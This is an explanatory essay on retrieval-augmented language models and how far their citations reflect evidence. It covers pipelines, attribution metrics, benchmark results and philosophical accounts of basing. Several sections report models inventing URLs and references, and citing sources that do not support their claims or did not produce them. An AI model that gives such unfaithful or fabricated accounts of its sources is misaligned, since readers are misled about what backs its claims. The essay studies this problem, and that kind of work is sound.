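# Retrieval augmentation and the evidence behind language model claims

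## How a language model answers from retrieved documents

A large language model is a program that writes text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it computes how probable every possible next token is, given the text so far, and adds one of the probable ones to the output. Training on a very large body of writing sets the numbers, called weights, that determine these probabilities. The weights alone let the model answer many factual questions. A model's memory, or "parametric knowledge" in the technical literature, is what it can produce from its weights with no document in its input. As a source of facts, memory is limited to what the training data cover, and it gives a reader nothing to check.

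Retrieval augmentation, or RAG (for "retrieval-augmented generation"), is meant to help with both. When a user asks a question, a search system fetches documents and software adds them to the model's input before the model answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a report by Hagen, Mothe and colleagues on a 2025 seminar of 39 researchers, divides the process into a retrieval phase, which finds relevant documents, and a generation phase, in which the model composes an answer that may link to them. Search engines that once returned ten links can now return a few paragraphs with references.

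The reader of an answer drawn from retrieved documents sees a claim with a number or link beside it. This citation might mean that the claim rests on evidence, or only that the model has repeated what somebody else wrote. Which it means depends partly on how the system works.

### From question to answer

Suppose a user asks what year Varrow Bridge, an invented example, opened. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (Oche, Folashade and colleagues, 2025) describes the kind of basic pipeline used in this example. Much of the work happens before the question arrives. Software splits the document collection into chunks of about a paragraph, because a short passage matches a specific question better than a long document does. A second program, the encoder, turns each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning.

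The system then turns the question into a search query, which in the simplest systems is just the user's own words. The encoder turns the query into an embedding too. To rank the chunks, the system multiplies the query's embedding by each chunk's embedding, number by number, and adds up the products. A high total means that the query and chunk are close in meaning, so a query about "financial earnings" can find a passage about "quarterly revenue" even though the two phrases share no words. Many systems add a re-ranker, a slower and more accurate model that processes the query together with each candidate passage and sorts the candidates again. Three to five passages typically remain.

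Both rankings measure relevance. A page that gives the wrong opening year for Varrow Bridge can rank as high as one that gives the right year, because the two pages are equally relevant to the bridge's opening.

Software next inserts the remaining retrieved passages into the model's input alongside the question. The model generates its answer token by token from this combined input, and citation markers appear next to claims if the designers have arranged for them. The model can still draw on what it learned in training, because it processes the documents with the same weights it would have used to answer without them.

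### The 2020 formulation

The term comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each and joined a retriever to a generator, a language model that was small by today's standards. Their main formula gives the probability of an answer as a sum over the retrieved passages:

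$$p(y\mid x)\;\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p_\eta(z\mid x)\;\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_\theta(y_i\mid x,\,z,\,y_{1:i-1})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is an answer with tokens $y_1$ to $y_N$, and $z$ is a passage. The sum runs over the $k$ passages that the retriever ranks highest (five or ten in training). The weight that the retriever, with parameters $\eta$, gives to passage $z$ for this question is $p_\eta(z\mid x)$, which is larger when the embeddings of the passage and the question are closer. The probability that the generator, with parameters $\theta$, gives to token $y_i$ is $p_\theta(y_i\mid x,z,y_{1:i-1})$, which depends on the question, that one passage and the tokens already written. Multiplying these probabilities over all the tokens gives the probability of the whole answer given that passage.

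The formula calculates how probable an answer would be with each passage alone, then takes a weighted average. Suppose the retriever finds two passages about Varrow Bridge. The first gives 1932 and gets a weight of 0.7, while the second gives 1934 and gets 0.3. If the generator writes "1932" with probability 0.9 from the first passage and 0.1 from the second, the total probability of "1932" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.66.

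The 0.7 weight reflects what helped the system answer its training questions. It is not the chance that the passage is right, because the system computes it without checking whether the passage is true. Lewis and colleagues trained the system on questions paired with answers, with no label to mark the correct passage, and training favoured whatever retrieval made the known answers more probable.

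On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the system matched the reference answer exactly 44.5% of the time, against 36.6% for the best memory-only model in the comparison. Lewis and colleagues found that when no retrieved passage contained the answer, the system still got 11.8% of questions right, where a program that can only copy out passages would have scored zero. They count this as an advantage, and it does improve accuracy, but it also means that a correct answer from a retrieval system may not have come from the retrieved text.

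A variant of the model can draw on a different passage for each token, so the weight it gives each passage can be tracked as it writes. When the model wrote a quiz clue naming two of Hemingway's novels, the weight on the passage that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* was high at the word "Sun" and then spread out across the passages. The generator on its own, given only "The Sun", completed the title. This suggests that the passage prompted the start of the title and the generator supplied the rest from memory.

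### Search under the model's control

Current assistants have moved far from the fixed, one-shot retrieval of traditional RAG. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts that design with systems that control when, what and how to retrieve while they work on a problem. *ITER* (2026), a paper on retrievers for such systems, traces the change to tools like WebGPT, which let the model search, examine the results and search again.

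When a language model "decides" to search, it outputs a search request instead of answer text. Software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input for the next round. In its guide for developers, OpenAI lists three such actions: running a web search, opening a page, and searching within a page. A reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers) can refine its searches as results come in.

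According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the equivalent guide for the company's Claude models, Claude searches for recent events, prices and other things that change, and answers questions about established facts directly. A question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, while a comparison can take ten or more. The opening year of an old bridge looks like an established fact, so under this policy Claude might well answer from memory, with no source. The policy is loose, though, and the guide's own worked example shows Claude searching for the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon, which is also an established fact.

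With Anthropic's basic search tool, every result goes into one input, and the model's internal computation determines how much each one affects the answer. This arrangement has no equivalent of the weighted sum. In newer versions, Claude can also write code that filters the results first, so its own output helps determine which retrieved text it receives.

Deep research systems search repeatedly and write a long cited report. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes one in which a lead model splits the question among several subordinate models. These search in parallel and send back condensed findings, which the lead model compiles into the report. The lead model therefore works partly from other models' summaries of pages.

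### Where the citation comes from

Standard RAG needs an extra mechanism to cite the documents it retrieves, according to *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025). Designers have three main ways to add one.

The simplest way to add citations is to have the model write them along with the answer. The prompt in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026), for example, instructs a research model to put document numbers in square brackets at the end of sentences and to use no prior knowledge, though the software cannot enforce that second instruction. The model generates the bracketed numbers as it does any other text, by predicting what should come next. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) measured a model's leaning towards a citation as the gap between its score for an opening bracket and its score for a full stop.

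Another way is to finish the text first and match sources to it afterwards. In Anthropic's research system, a separate "CitationAgent" goes through the finished report and the retrieved documents, looking for places to attach references. The search found these documents before the system wrote the report, so the report may well have drawn on them. Other systems start looking for sources only after the draft is complete, so the draft cannot have been based on them.

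Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing while writing with citing afterwards, mostly using one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Two annotators from a university library judged that the cited evidence backed every claim in 78% of answers when the model added citations afterwards and in 69% when it cited while writing. Retrieval mattered more than timing. On a fact-checking dataset, adding retrieval raised the citation score for citing while writing from 27% to 77%. Results from such a small model are weak evidence of how often today's assistants err. But they show that a citation added afterwards can fit its sentence at least as well as one written with it, so a good fit is a poor clue to where the sentence came from.

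In the remaining method, software ties citations to exact passages of text. In Anthropic's *Citations* feature, software splits the supplied documents into sentences, the model outputs its references in a fixed format, and a parser converts each reference into the quoted words and their position in the document. Taking the words directly from the document guards against invented quotations, but the model still chooses which sentence to cite and can choose the wrong one. Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Search* describes a system that marks the start and end of a segment of the answer, links the segment to one or more web sources and attaches confidence scores. In its sample weather report, a sentence about temperatures has a score of 0.87, and a sentence about rain has two sources, scored 0.63 and 0.65.

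The methods overlap in practice, since software can determine exactly which source a model-written reference points to. All of them also omit information. OpenAI, for example, notes that the full list of pages consulted is often longer than the list of pages cited. With any of these methods, a citation can be correct, meaning that the passage supports the sentence, but unfaithful, meaning that the model did not use the passage to produce the sentence.

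### Evidence, testimony and assertion

The philosophical notions of evidence, testimony and assertion help in judging what these citations are worth. A text is evidence for a claim, or gives it evidential support, when the text is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Testimony is someone's spoken or written statement taken as a source of belief, as when a friend says he got a puppy and you believe him. Philosophers disagree about whether testimony can generate knowledge or only transmit it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains. To assert something is to put it forward as true and thereby become answerable for it. Someone who writes "The bridge opened in 1932" asserts when the bridge opened, while someone who writes "the society's website gives 1932" asserts only that the website gives that date.

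The definition of evidence has an exact form in Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. For a claim $H$ and a piece of evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}$$

The odds on the claim after the evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

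Suppose the initial odds that Varrow Bridge opened in 1932 are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The model then retrieves a local history society's page that gives 1932. If such a page would give 1932 with probability 0.9 if that were the true year, and with probability 0.05 if it were not, the likelihood ratio is 18. The new odds are 4.5 to 1, a probability of about 82%. The ratio is high mainly because the 0.05 is so low. If the society were careless enough to raise it to 0.45, the same page would have a ratio of only 2.

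### One question, four cases

The user asks when Varrow Bridge opened, and the assistant replies that it opened in 1932 and links to the society's page. The assistant could have produced this reply in at least four ways.

- In the reading case, the model has nothing about the bridge in memory. It searches, the page gives 1932, and the answer follows the page.
- In the memory case, the model would have answered 1932 without any search. It attaches the page because the page agrees.
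- In the conflict case, the model's memory gives 1934 and the page gives 1932. The reply follows the page, though it could have gone the other way.
- In the copying case, the model reads 1932 in the page, but the society took the year from another website and never checked it.

The user cannot tell these cases apart, because the sentence and the link are the same in each. The calculation fits some cases better than others. If the retrieved page was copied from another website, for example, also finding the original would add almost no evidence. An exact copy gives 1932 whenever the original does, whether or not the year is right, so once either page has been counted as evidence, the other has a likelihood ratio of 1.

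One view is that retrieval gives the model evidence. The page makes 1932 more probable, and a claim based on the page has support that a claim from memory alone lacks, much as a historian's claim is better supported after checking an archive. The rival view is that the model only relays testimony. On this view, the society vouched for 1932 and the assistant reworded its statement without adding support. Both sides can accept every number in the calculation. They disagree about whether the model's claim is really based on the page, and about whether searching for pages, choosing among them and comparing them adds any support beyond what the society supplied.

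## Attributable, supported and true: three standards for a cited claim

Whether retrieval provides evidence for a model's claims depends partly on what a citation has to show. A reader who calls a cited sentence "supported" may mean any of three separate things: that the source says it, that the evidence favours it, or that it is true.

- A claim is attributable to a source when someone who reads the source would agree that the source states or implies the claim.
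- A text supports a claim when its likelihood ratio is above 1, as the history society's page did for 1932. Someone deciding what to believe has to consider more than one text, so a claim is supported overall only if it is probable given all the relevant evidence within reach.
- A claim is true when it matches the facts. "Varrow Bridge opened in 1932" is true if the bridge opened in 1932, whatever anyone has written about it.

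A reader can check attribution with only the sentence and the cited page. Checking whether the evidence as a whole supports the claim requires the other evidence too, and a supported claim can still be false.

### Where the standards come apart

The difference between an attributable claim and a true one is clearest when the source is wrong. Suppose Varrow Bridge opened in 1934, but the history society's page gives 1932 because of a typing error. An assistant that writes "the bridge opened in 1932" and cites the page makes a claim that is attributable but false. The claim may even be well supported, if the society is usually careful and no other record survives, because good evidence is sometimes misleading.

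A claim can also be true without being attributable. If the bridge did open in 1932 but the assistant cites a county page about repainting it, a reader who follows the link finds nothing about the opening. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a real case in which a research system wrote that a $1 billion investment by the accounting firm PwC was about 0.5% of its annual fee income, and cited a source that does not contain the percentage. The figure came from other documents that the system had in its input but did not cite.

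Whether a claim is attributable to a page is a separate question from whether the page is evidence for it. A caption that dates a photograph of a bus on the bridge to August 1932 is evidence that the bridge opened that year, since it rules out every later year. But the claim isn't attributable to the caption, because nobody would say that, according to the caption, the bridge opened in 1932. A website that fills in missing dates at random might give 1932 as the opening year. The claim is then attributable to the website, but the website is no evidence for it, because it was just as likely to print 1932 if the bridge opened in some other year.

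In other cases the cited page is real evidence, but the rest of the evidence outweighs it. The society's page left the odds on 1932 at 4.5 to 1. Suppose a further search finds a June 1934 newspaper report of the opening ceremony. If the probability of such a report existing is 0.02 given that the bridge opened in 1932, and 0.6 given that it did not, the report's likelihood ratio is 1/30. If the two sources are independent, the odds on 1932 fall to 0.15 to 1, a probability of about 13%, although the sentence "the bridge opened in 1932" is still just as attributable to the society's page.

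An answer can also mislead by omission, even when every sentence in it is attributable and true. A user might ask whether lorries can safely cross the bridge. According to the latest inspection report, the deck passed its load test and the railings are new, but a crack in the north pier makes the bridge unsafe for heavy vehicles. If the assistant mentions only the deck and the railings, citing the report correctly for each, the user will probably conclude that lorries can cross. Checking each sentence against its source would not reveal the omission.

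### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) gives the usual definition of attribution, called "attributable to identified sources", or AIS. A sentence $s$, read as of a time $t$, is attributable to a set of passages $P$ if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the statement "According to $P$, $s$". The time matters because the meaning of a sentence like "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" depends on the year.

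Many sentences need rewriting before anyone can apply the test. If a user asks how old Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers "he was 25 years old", the answer has to be read in context as the claim that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A paragraph that gives his birth date as 25 February 1943 and the release date as November 1968 passes the test, although it does not state his age. Attribution therefore covers what a reader can work out from a source, including by arithmetic.

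How much inference to allow is less clear. In one example from Rashkin and colleagues, the source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the sentence to check gives the length of the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy as 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a reader has to know that those three films make up the trilogy. Because readers differ in background knowledge, Rashkin and colleagues had five annotators judge each example and took the majority answer. Before seeing the source, the annotators judged whether the output made sense, because people who can see the source are tempted to fill in what the output left unclear.

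Annotators had to reject an output if it was misleadingly worded, lacked important context or changed even a slight detail, and one bad phrase was enough to fail the whole output. Under these rules the answer about lorries should fail, because it leaves out the warning about the pier, which is in the source it cites. If the warning had been only in a document the assistant didn't cite, the annotators would have had no way to notice the omission.

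Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth and source quality out of scope. They treat the source as the reference and suggest measuring its quality separately. The mistyped year therefore counts as a success under AIS. Much of the later literature uses "support" to mean attribution in this sense, so readers can easily think the scores measure more than they do.

### Machines as judges

Checking citations by hand is slow, so most benchmarks use software. One automatic test uses an entailment model, also called a natural language inference model, which estimates how likely it is that one text (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The software enters the cited passage as the premise and the sentence that cites it as the hypothesis, then counts the sentence as attributable if the score for "implies" is high enough. For example, a passage that says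 a bridge opened in 1932 would imply "the bridge opened in 1932" but not "the bridge opened in 1932 to relieve traffic in the town", because the passage doesn't include the reason.

Benchmarks now often use a large language model with written instructions to judge support. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o label each citation as giving full, partial or no support. In the prompt, they suggested asking whether it would be accurate to put "according to the citation" before the statement, which is nearly the same as the AIS test.

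They compared these labels with those of human assessors on answers from 45 entries to a retrieval competition. GPT-4o and the assessor chose the same label for 56% of 6,742 pairs, each consisting of a sentence and its first cited passage. The assessors found no support in 35% of the pairs, and GPT-4o in only 18%. GPT-4o often chose "partial support" when the passage was on the right topic but did not support the sentence. It also confused near-synonyms, such as police and security specialists, and sometimes missed a claim at the end of a long sentence.

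Human assessors also made mistakes. Some overlooked a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. Others marked a sentence as supported when the passage had nothing to do with it, perhaps because they already believed the sentence. An independent assessor rejudged a sample of 537 disagreements between the original assessors and GPT-4o. Where the original assessor had worked unaided, the independent assessor agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time. Because some of the disagreements were human errors, the 56% is not simply a measure of GPT-4o's accuracy.

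Agreement rose to 72% on another set of topics, where the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. The label may have helped them read more carefully, or they may have deferred to it. The assessors and GPT-4o agreed much more closely on whole systems, which they ranked in a similar order. A machine judge like GPT-4o is therefore safer for comparing how well two systems cite than for deciding whether a particular citation is good.

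Newer checkers seem considerably better, at least at catching definite errors. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a test in which researchers changed some citations in a scientific manuscript to point to the wrong papers. In each of three repetitions, an automatic auditor flagged every altered citation and raised no false alarms on the others. But a citation to the wrong paper is easier to detect than a passage that supports only part of a sentence, and people and machines disagreed most about partial support.

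### Citation recall and citation precision

A score for a whole answer has to penalise both missing citations and bad ones. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined a pair of measures that do this:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{sentences that their citations fully support}}{\text{sentences that need a citation}}\qquad\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{T_{fs}+T_{ps}}{N}$$

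In the formula for precision, $N$ is the number of citations in the answer and $T_{fs}$ is the number that fully support their sentence. $T_{ps}$ is the number that support only part of their sentence, counted only when the sentence's citations together support all of it and no single one does so alone. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with one source for each benefit. Neither source supports the whole sentence, but penalising them would discourage systems from combining sources.

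Under this scheme, every statement about the outside world needs a citation, even "The Pope is Catholic", but statements about the system itself and questions to the user do not.

An answer might have ten sentences that need a citation, and twelve citations in total. Five of the sentences have seven citations between them, each of which fully supports its sentence. A sixth has two citations, each supporting a different half of it. Three more have one irrelevant citation each, and the last has none. The citations fully support six of the ten sentences, so recall is 60%. Nine of the twelve citations count as supporting, so precision is 75%. Their harmonic mean, $F_1$, is about 67%.

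A system can easily score well on recall or precision alone. Citing every page on the web after every sentence would give it high recall but very low precision. If it cited only one sentence in ten, but did so perfectly, it would have 100% precision and 10% recall.

When Liu and colleagues had people check four search assistants in early 2023, average recall was 51.5% and average precision 74.5%. Those systems are long out of date, but it still matters that their precision was higher because they often copied or closely paraphrased the pages they cited. A program that pasted sentences from web pages and linked to them would score perfectly on both measures, even when the pages were wrong.

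### Citation accuracy in research reports

The most widely used citation scores for deep research systems come from *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Experts wrote 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracts each statement from a report with the URL it cites, and merges duplicates. Software fetches the page, and the judge decides whether it supports the statement. On a sample of 100 statement-page pairs, the judge agreed with people on 96% of those they had marked as supported and 92% of the rest. Agreement was much higher than in the retrieval competition, probably in part because a yes-or-no question has no middle label.

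Citation accuracy is the share of supported pairs in each report, averaged over the set of tasks $T$:

$$\text{citation accuracy}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\frac{N_{s,t}}{N_{u,t}}$$

Here $N_{u,t}$ is the number of distinct pairs in the report on task $t$, and $N_{s,t}$ is the number the judge accepts. This is a form of precision. It ignores sentences without citations, but a report with no citations scores zero for its task.

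The four dedicated research systems scored from 78% (OpenAI) to 90% (Perplexity). Ordinary models with a search tool scored from 39% (a Perplexity model) to 94% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). These reports date from April and May 2025, and newer models have since replaced the systems that wrote them.

A page can support a statement only if the page exists. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the addresses in reports from ten of the systems on the same benchmark. Between 5% and 18% of a system's addresses did not open. They searched for each dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy meant that the page had once existed. They counted addresses with no copy as invented, which gave rates of 3% to 13%.

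Support and existence do not rise and fall together, as the figures for seven of these systems show.

| System | Citation accuracy (Du and colleagues) | Supported citations per report (Du and colleagues) | Addresses counted as invented (Rao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 94.0% | 9.8 | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 93.7% | 32.5 | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 88.4% | 4.8 | 8.8% |
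| GPT-4.1 with search | 87.8% | 4.4 | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 81.8% | 32.9 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 | 3.5% |

OpenAI's research system has the lowest citation accuracy in the table but also one of the lowest rates of invented URLs. It seems to have mostly cited real pages but overstated what was on them. GPT-4o Search Preview had higher citation accuracy, but about one in eleven of the URLs it cited appears never to have existed.

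Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invention as lower bounds. That seems too confident, because a real page would count as invented if it vanished before the archive copied it. They make a stronger case when they warn that a support score can overstate a system's performance if it assumes that every address works. If 80% of the pages that open support their statements, but a fifth of all addresses do not open, only 64% of the citations lead a reader to a supporting page.

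The problem persisted in somewhat newer models. Rao and colleagues also collected 168,021 addresses from answers to experts' questions in 32 fields. The share that failed to open was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate reached 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. But dead links are the easiest citation error to fix. When the models could test addresses with a small program and revise their answers, the share of confirmed dead links fell below 1% for all three. The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors.

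Invented references have also spread into scientific papers. *MuninAI* (2026) cites an audit that estimates there were around 146,000 in the preprints and journal articles of 2025. Such estimates need a baseline, because human authors have always made mistakes in their references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) measures the rate of references that match no known work, treats the rate before language models came into use as the ordinary level of error, and attributes the later excess to the models.

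### Real papers that do not back the claim

Language models' biomedical citations often lead to real papers that don't fully support the claims. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which presents a set of unsolved biomedical research questions, also audits citations by GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4. Almost all of the citations by Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 led to real papers, but a smaller share of GLM-5.1's did. A judge model then compared 4,649 of the real papers with the claims that cited them. It judged that 37% fully supported the claim, 47% supported part of it and 16% were the wrong paper. A different judge model put the wrong-paper share at 11%, so the exact rate is uncertain.

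A high rate of partial support is worrying in this field. For example, a paper that reports a drug's effect in mice partly supports a sentence about its effect in patients, but not the part that matters to a doctor. The audit also found no detectable link between citing the wrong paper and giving an otherwise poorly grounded answer. On this evidence, a reader who finds a citation to the wrong paper learns little about the rest of the answer.

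### From attribution to truth

A citation score is informative about truth only when combined with the reliability of the cited pages. Suppose 90% of a system's cited claims are attributable. If the pages are right about such claims 95% of the time, about 86% of the cited claims are both attributable and true. If the pages are right only 60% of the time, that figure falls to 54%, while the citation score stays at 90%.

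Some benchmarks try to measure accuracy directly. *DRACO* (2026), from Perplexity, has 100 tasks adapted from requests that users made to the company's research system. Experts, working with a language model, wrote about 39 criteria for each task, and a judge model marks each criterion as met or unmet. Roughly half of the criteria concern factual accuracy. Perplexity's own system, running on Claude Opus 4.6, performed best, scoring 67.9% on factual accuracy and 64.6% on citation quality.

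Nearly all the accuracy criteria are facts that a report must state correctly, so the accuracy score mostly measures how many expected facts the report includes, rather than how much of what it says is true. If the criteria carry equal weight, a report that gets 14 of 20 expected facts right and omits the other six scores 70% without making any false claims. A report that states all 20 and adds ten false claims could score 100%, unless one of the few negative criteria covers them. The citation quality score measures whether the report cites primary sources, such as a company's own filing instead of a news story about it. It does not measure how many citations support their sentences, so 64.6% does not mean that a third of the citations fail.

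Scores on this benchmark also depend heavily on the judge. The same top system scored 50% overall with GPT-5.2 as judge, 71% with Gemini 3 Pro and 76% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steel.dev, which collects published results, lists newer models with much higher overall scores, up to 86.4% for Claude Mythos 5 by June 2026. Anthropic ran that evaluation itself, with another of its models as judge. Reports have very probably improved, since Anthropic's successive models scored higher under the same judge. But the leaderboard has no separate citation score, so it doesn't show whether citations improved.

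*DREAM* (2026), which compared three open-source research systems, suggests that a capable model can write an informative report that gives the reader almost nothing to check. Tongyi Deep Research ranked second for factuality, with a score of 55, but scored 1 out of 100 for citation integrity because it rarely tied a claim to a particular source. A system built on Claude Opus 4.6, a far stronger model, scored below 5 on citations for the same reason.

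These scores also influence how developers build new systems. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a small research model with a reward that weights a report's content at 0.5 and its citation quality at 0.2. The factual criteria for content come from documents that software retrieved in advance, so the model earns reward for agreeing with those documents, whether or not they are right.

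Overall support is harder to score than attribution or accuracy. The judge in *DeepResearch Bench* checks only the cited page, so it would miss a newspaper from 1934 that contradicts that page. To catch such a contradiction, or an answer that misleads by selection, a judge would have to look for evidence that the report left out. Expert criteria can catch some omissions. For example, an expert on bridges could require any answer about lorries to mention the crack in the pier, but the criteria cover only the omissions that the expert anticipated.

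## What it takes for a claim to be based on evidence

A model can cite a page that correctly states a claim and supports it, even if the page had nothing to do with why the model made the claim. Philosophers call the missing connection the basing relation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, it connects a reason to a belief when the person holds the belief for that reason.

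Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, describes a student who answers correctly while ignoring the teacher's explanation. The explanation is sound, so good grounds for the answer exist. But if the student guessed, her answer is not based on those grounds, and she does not know the answer.

A belief can be based on a bad reason. *Epistemic Reasons II*, a survey of the subject, gives the example of Bobby, who expects to meet an old friend again because he read it in a fortune cookie. That is a terrible reason, but it is his reason. The survey contrasts him with Jessie, whose brain lesion makes beliefs pop into her head. The lesion explains why she has those beliefs, but it is not her reason for holding them.

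The basing relation matters most in the memory case from the Varrow Bridge example, where the model would have answered 1932 without the history society's page and cites the page because it agrees with that answer. Whether the claim is based on the page depends on which account of basing is right.

### The causal account

On the causal account, a belief is based on a reason if the reason causes or sustains the belief. In the bridge case, the year came from memory. The page caused the citation but not the claim, so the claim is not based on the page.

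The standard problem is that a reason can cause a belief in the wrong way, through what philosophers call a deviant causal chain. In Alvin Plantinga's example, you suddenly see Sylvia, get rattled, drop your tea and scald your leg. Your belief that you see Sylvia helped cause your belief that your leg hurts, but it is not evidence that your leg hurts.

Something similar can happen in a language model. Suppose a page names the engineer of Varrow Bridge but not the year it opened, and the name prompts the model to produce 1932 from memory. The page helped cause the claim but contains no evidence about the year. Lewis and colleagues' system may have worked this way when a passage prompted the start of a Hemingway title and the generator supplied the rest.

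Kevin McCain counts only direct causes, which rules out the Sylvia case because the spilled tea comes in between. But then a conclusion reached in two steps depends on the premises of the first step without being based on them. If a lead model writes a report from other models' summaries of pages, the report would be based on the summaries and not on the pages. John Turri instead requires that the evidence cause the belief through one of the believer's cognitive traits, such as a habit of drawing a certain kind of inference. This suits language models better, because a page that gives 1932 affects the answer through the model's general ability to answer questions from passages, whereas the engineer's name affects it through a loose association.

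### The counterfactual account

On a simple counterfactual account, whether a belief is based on a reason depends on what would happen to the belief without that reason. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes a similar account, on which a belief is based on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or drop the belief on losing the reason. The model would still answer 1932 without the page, so again the claim is not based on the page.

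This version has trouble with overdetermination, where two causes are each enough to produce the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the centre. The table would stand on the corner legs alone or on the centre leg alone. If legs support the table only when removing them would make it fall, then neither the corner legs nor the centre leg supports it, which is absurd.

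Marshall Swain proposed a broader version, on which a belief is also based on a reason that would have caused it if the actual cause had been absent. The claim about the bridge now counts as based on the page, because the page would have led the model to answer 1932 if its memory had been blank. This version is too broad for citations, because it would cover nearly any page in the input that agreed with the answer, even one that had no effect. Joseph Tolliver raised a similar objection. Suppose a student measures a pendulum's length and uses it to calculate the period. Because she could have calculated the length from the period, Swain's account wrongly implies that her belief about the length is based on her belief about the period.

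### The doxastic account

On the doxastic account, a belief is based on a reason if the believer thinks it is a good reason to hold the belief. A model would very likely answer yes if asked whether the society's page is a good reason to accept 1932. If that answer expresses what the model believes, then on this account the claim is based on the page.

Critics object that this condition over-intellectualizes basing. A small child who hears barking and believes there is a dog outside has a reason for her belief, though she may have no concept of evidence. Language models, however, write fluently about evidence, so the condition is too easy for them to meet.

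In another counterexample, Ezekiel believes whatever his cult leader tells him, and the leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. Ezekiel accepts this, but his belief that it is raining is still based on the rain. Similarly, a developer who instructs a model to treat the pages it cites as its reasons may not cause its claims to be based on those pages.

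Keith Allen Korcz, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, combines the causal and doxastic accounts. On his view, judging a reason to be good can make it a basis for a belief, but only if that judgment comes from the belief and the reason. His view gives the most sensible verdict on the bridge because it considers how the model came to attach the page. If the model compared the page with the year it remembered, and would have changed or hedged its answer had the two disagreed, the claim is now based on the page as well as on memory. The same is true of a person who looks up a date she already remembers. If the model picked the page only because "1932" appeared on it, the claim is still based on memory alone.

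### When memory and the page would each have sufficed

Suppose the model has 1932 in memory, the page also gives 1932, and both contribute to the answer, although either would have been enough. The claim is then based on both, just as a five-legged table rests on all five legs even if four would hold it up. Citing only the page is honest but omits the contribution from the model's memory.

This is hard to tell apart from a case where the page has no effect. If the centre leg were an inch too short, it would carry no weight unless the other legs gave way, yet the table would look just as steady. Likewise, *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) points out that the output cannot show whether the model read a fact or recalled it when both routes lead to the same text.

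Deleting the page and checking whether the claim changes is not a reliable test either. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that researchers who study neural networks by removing or altering one component at a time will systematically miss causes when each of several is sufficient on its own. *ContextCite* (2024), which presents a tool for tracing statements to the input by removing sentences from it, acknowledges the same limitation. The tool finds no source for a fact that the model can state without the input. Likewise, if the input contains two copies of the society's page, deleting either one changes nothing, so the claim seems to be based on neither.

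McCain's definition of basing suggests a better test, which is to keep the page, remove every other cause of the claim, and see whether the model still makes it. Erasing a single fact from a model's memory is hard, but a researcher can instead edit the page so that it disagrees with memory. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Of 220 claims that the model could also produce without the page, 191 (87%) followed the edited page. So even when a model has a fact in memory, its answer may come from the page.

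In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether an answer came from the input or from memory, without creating a conflict between the two. When either would have sufficed, the classifier assigned 87.1% of answers to the input. The two figures probably match by coincidence, since editing a page reveals which source a model follows when they disagree, while the classifier estimates which one it uses when they agree. Both results also come from small models. Still, they both suggest that when a page contains the answer, these models mostly use the page.

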